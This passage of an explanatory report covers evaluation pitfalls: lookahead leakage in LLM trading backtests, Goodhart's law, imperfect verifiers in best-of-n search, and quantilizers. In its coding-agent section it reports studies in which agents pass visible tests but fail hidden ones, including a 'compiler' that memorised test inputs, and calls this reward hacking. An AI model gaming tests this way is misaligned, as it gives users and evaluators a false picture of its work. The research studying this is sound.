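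A ratio of 35 would make most readers suspicious, and Gençay describes the strategy as a deliberately extreme case. A leak that raised a ratio from 0.3 to 0.9 would be much harder to notice. His own data have a milder problem because, like the hedge fund data described earlier, they leave out most of the failures, in this case companies that disappeared from the market during the test years. This inflates the results of strategies that pick shares, which makes their failure in his experiments more convincing.

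Since statistics can't remove leakage, the testing system has to prevent it. The approved tools that Gençay's agent uses exclude future data, and the system carries out each trade the day after the signal. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels every record with the time it became available, so an agent deciding at noon on 3 March can access only records that were available by then. A company's quarterly accounts become available when the regulator accepts the filing, which can be weeks after the quarter ends.

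### Models that already know the outcomes

Controlling the data supplied in a backtest is not enough if the model's training data included the outcomes. The training data of a language model trained in 2025 may include which companies did well in 2021, so the model can pick them in a backtest of that year without access to later prices.

Researchers often rely on the developer's stated training cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as if living on a past date. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three safeguards with multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated facts, such as monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They measured knowledge on 1,340 of these, excluding figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would get about 27% right.

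GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but reported knowing only 38% of the full set of facts. Among the facts it reported not knowing, it was right on 75% of those dated before its knowledge cutoff and 33% of those dated after it. Discarding the outcomes a model reports knowing would therefore leave most of the problem in place. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a date before the outcome reduced its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy.

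Stated cutoffs were also a poor guide to what models could recall. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its recall accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. Such a low score doesn't prove that a model knows nothing about a period, because, as *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) notes, a failed recall test applies only to the way the questions were asked.

A model may know an outcome without using it to trade. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, examined this by reducing the influence of remembered outcomes on five models' trades. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and traded shares in five very large companies. The adjustment cut one model's average backtested return by 67%. It made little difference to the three larger models' returns in 2025, which the researchers treated as out-of-sample. This suggests that the adjustment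 removed memory more than skill, at least in those three.

Few papers guard against the possibility that the model was trained on data from the test period. In Zhang's audit of research on trading with language models, 51 papers had a test period that was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff. Only one of these papers used a model trained solely on text from before the test period, tested after the cutoff, or traded live.

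Testing only on events after the cutoff avoids the leak, but the available period is usually short. Cai and colleagues used 44 trading days from March to May 2026, after the cutoff of every model they tested. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over 44 days has a standard error of about 2.4, so such a test can't confirm even an excellent strategy. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives this lack of statistical power as a reason to measure a model's memory instead. The test question is whether a company's shares rose or fell on a particular day, with "unknown" as a third option. Models often recalled outcomes from years in their training data and chose "unknown" for later years.

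Another common check compares results before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that most trading agents' high backtested returns vanish after the cutoff. Memory is a plausible cause, but market conditions also differ between the two periods.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found another flaw in this check. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that the check treats as a sign of leakage. A model's general knowledge grows stale after its cutoff, so it forecasts events soon after the cutoff better than later ones.

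Zhang and Stadie proved that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions the evaluator scores, so the evaluator needs outside information. If the exact cutoff is known, a sudden drop in accuracy at that date points to leakage, because ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. The evaluator can also compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen the outcomes. With these methods, the researchers found one sign of leakage concentrated at a cutoff. Five models had looked suspicious under the simple comparison, but the researchers found no significant leakage in them at the cutoffs they tested. A small drop at the cutoff doesn't rule out leakage about older events, which more of the training text may describe.

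Even a vague memory of the outcome can inflate a model's score considerably. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without that memory, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

### Lucky plans and plans that exploit the scorer

A score can also be wrong because it measures something slightly different from what the user wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

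- Regressional: choosing a high score also means choosing a large error in the score. When the error is random, this is the winner's curse.
- Extremal: the score tracks the goal for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones. Short calls may go with satisfied customers until a search finds a plan that ends every call after ten seconds.
- Causal: changing the score directly breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.
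- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal manipulates the score.

Corrections for selection deal only with regressional error, and they need a good estimate of its size. To distinguish a lucky plan from one that exploits the scorer, the evaluator can run the plan on fresh tasks with the same scorer, and also check the outcomes independently, for example by calling the customers. A lucky plan's score will usually fall on the fresh tasks, while a plan that exploits the scorer will keep its high score there but do worse on the independent check.

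The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only limited harm. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, a higher score can come with a lower true value among the top-scoring candidates. In that case, a wider search makes the choice worse.

### Coding agents and visible tests

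*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its 2022 models too weak to manipulate a score on purpose, but warned that later models might. By 2026, researchers were measuring the gap between coding agents' test results and what users had asked for.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that checked each required feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might sort records, while a hidden one might join two tables and then sort the result. The written specification required everything in the hidden tests.

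The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for tasks where the researchers' own solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points where it had more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. With Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

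Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing what the user wanted. Some cases were blatant, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. In other programs, features worked separately but not together, which could be unintentional. Weaker models had larger gaps, which a lack of skill explains at least as well as deliberate gaming does. Whatever the cause, the visible score was misleading, and correcting it for the number of attempts would not have revealed the failures.

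Selection does not always increase reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues also measured it in the research agents that their self-improving system produced. The agents wrote small programs to speed up calculations on graphics chips and saw only each program's speed in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into complete training runs to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that engineers developed by hand. The search judged the agents on private data rather than the scores they could see, which may have helped. With only 38 cases, some of the improvement could also be chance.

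### Why a wider search can favour the scorer's mistakes

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how an imperfect verifier, a program or model that scores answers for correctness, affects the choice of the best answer. Two rates describe a verifier at any passing score. The true positive rate, T, is the share of correct answers that pass, and the false positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that pass. If a share π of all answers is correct, then

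share of passing answers that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The same calculation applies to plans. Suppose an agent can write a very large number of plans, of which 20% are good, and a consistent scorer sorts them into four bands. The table shows a typical thousand of these plans.

| Score | Good plans | Bad plans | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| High | 90 | 24 | 79% |
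| Middle | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| Low | 20 | 560 | 3% |

The scorer is useful over most of its range. If the company accepts any plan with a high or top score, T is 50%, F is 5%, and 71% of the accepted plans are good. But the top band contains plans that happen to exploit a flaw in the scorer. If the company accepts only plans in that band, T is 5%, F is 2%, and 38% of the accepted plans are good.

Taking the highest scorer from a larger group has the same effect as raising the passing score. With these figures, the chance that the chosen plan is good depends on how many plans the agent writes:

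| Plans written | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 56% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 38% |

At first, a wider search helps because it finds more plans in the high band. Beyond about 16 plans, it increasingly finds plans that the scorer has mistakenly rated too highly.

Dorner and colleagues proved that this decline can't happen if a higher score always means that an answer is at least as likely to be correct. Even then, accuracy can level off below 100%, at a limit that depends on the ratio of T to F at the highest scores. If 20% of plans are good, a very wide search reaches 99% accuracy only if good plans are about 400 times as likely as bad ones to get those scores.

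### A narrow test may not predict a wide search

*The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) examines how reliability changes with the width of a search, meaning the number of candidates from which the system picks the best. It uses existing collections of answers to 127 school mathematics problems and 164 programming tasks, from pairs of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A mathematics answer's score was how often the same answer appeared in a separate sample, and a program's score was the share of model-written tests it passed.

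Wider searches improved average accuracy in all four cases, but some problems got much worse.

| Model and tasks | Width | Average accuracy | Problems that lost more than 1 point | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | 1 to 4,096 | 77% to 88% | 14 of 127 | 48 |
| 70B, mathematics | 1 to 4,096 | 93% to 97% | 3 of 127 | 36 |
| 8B, programming | 1 to 100 | 54% to 72% | 10 of 164 | 72 |
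| 70B, programming | 1 to 100 | 74% to 79% | 4 of 164 | 60 |

In mathematics, this can happen when a model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 48% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a wide search will almost always choose the wrong one. Similarly, a company could see its average rise and not notice that the chosen plans handle one group of customers' requests worse and worse.

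Testing a narrow search may not show how a wider one will perform. Fitas calculated the range of best-of-100 accuracies on the programming tasks that were compatible with the exact average accuracy at every width from 1 to 8. For the smaller model, the range was 0.19 to 0.99, and the actual figure was 0.72. For the larger model, the range was 0.31 to nearly 1, and the actual figure was 0.79. Fitas constructed the extremes to show what is possible and doesn't claim that they are typical. More testing at widths 1 to 8 would not narrow these ranges, because they were calculated from the exact averages.

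This happens because the two searches draw their winners from different parts of the score range. The winner of a best-of-8 search comes from the top 1% of candidates only 8% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100. If every plan in the top band of the four-band example were good, instead of 38% of them, accuracy would rise from 56% to 68% for best-of-8 and from 41% to 98% for best-of-100.

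Dorner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. On one mathematics question, different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy when choosing from up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged as the number of answers grew.

Fitas's remedy is to keep each candidate's rank and check some candidates' true quality across the top of the score range:

1. Generate and score a large pool of candidates, and record each one's percentile.
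2. Choose candidates for an independent check, sampling more heavily near the top. The top 1–2% should supply roughly as many as the top 10–20%.
3. To estimate the accuracy of best-of-n, give each checked candidate a weight proportional to how often a candidate at its percentile would win. For a percentile u between 0 and 1, this is n × u^(n−1). Then divide the weight by how heavily step 2 sampled that percentile.

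The company can use the same checks for every width it is considering. Fitas compared this method with checking candidates uniformly at random, using 500 checks each time, and recorded the largest error at any width from 1 to 100. The method reduced the 95th percentile of that error from 14.3 to 6.0 percentage points for the smaller programming model and from 7.9 to 4.8 for the larger one.

The number of resource-intensive checks grows only with the logarithm of the search width, but the number of candidates to generate and score grows in proportion to the width itself. For a given accuracy, moving from best-of-10 to best-of-100 takes roughly 1.7 times as many checks and ten times as many candidates. The method also assumes that the candidates are independent, the scorer stays the same and the checks are correct. An agent that uses its scores to write the next plan violates independence,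 and Fitas leaves that case to future work.

### Choosing at random among good plans

If many of the scorer's mistakes are among the highest-scoring plans, a system could avoid always picking the plan with the top score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a system, called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

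A quantilizer starts with a source of ordinary plans, such as plans people have used before. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top share q. If q is 10%, it is at most ten times as likely to pick any particular plan as a random draw from the source. If one in 10,000 plans from the source would cause a disaster that the score doesn't capture, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking such a plan, while a system that always takes the highest-scoring plan might pick one every time.

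In the example of the four bands, a random choice from the top 10% of a thousand plans would be good 68% of the time, compared with 38% for the highest scorer. When the scorer has no such flaw, choosing at random does slightly worse. In the running example of 100 plans with only random errors, a random choice from the top ten has a true success rate of about 65% on average, compared with 67% for the winner.

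Whether choosing at random among the top-scoring plans helps depends on where the plans come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that a quantilizing agent loses little when only a small fraction of the situations it can choose have a false reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly explains that optimising too hard leads away from typical choices, which avoid extremal errors. But an agent that has learned to exploit a test might write dozens of plans that use the same trick. If those plans fill the top 10%, choosing among them at random offers no protection. The risk also accumulates with repeated use, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure per choice becomes about a 63% risk of at least one failure over 1,000 independent choices.

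Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simple games with flawed scores. One game, for example, rewarded leaning forward instead of moving forward without falling. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human attempts and, in all three games, did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise the flawed score. But compared with an agent that imitated all the human attempts, they did clearly better in only one game and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also showed that the theoretical guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can understate a plan's true value, and that without this limit a quantilizer may be a worse choice than plain imitation.

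### A plan that changes its own conditions

Even an accurate score on representative tasks can mislead if using the plan changes the conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of choosing sites for windmills with an accurate model of wind speeds. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind, and the model's predictions will no longer hold.

A customer-service plan can fail in the same way. Suppose a plan refunds any order under $20 without questions. On 300 fresh requests from last month, scored correctly, it satisfies 85% of customers at an average cost of $6 per request. Once the company adopts the plan, customers learn about the easy refunds and the number of requests triples. The plan may still satisfy 85% of customers, but its total cost is three times what the company expected. Testing more of last month's requests would not have revealed the problem, because those customers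 didn't know about the policy. A short trial with a few customers might miss it too, because word would have little time to spread. The company would need to introduce the plan gradually and track the number of requests as well as the success rate.
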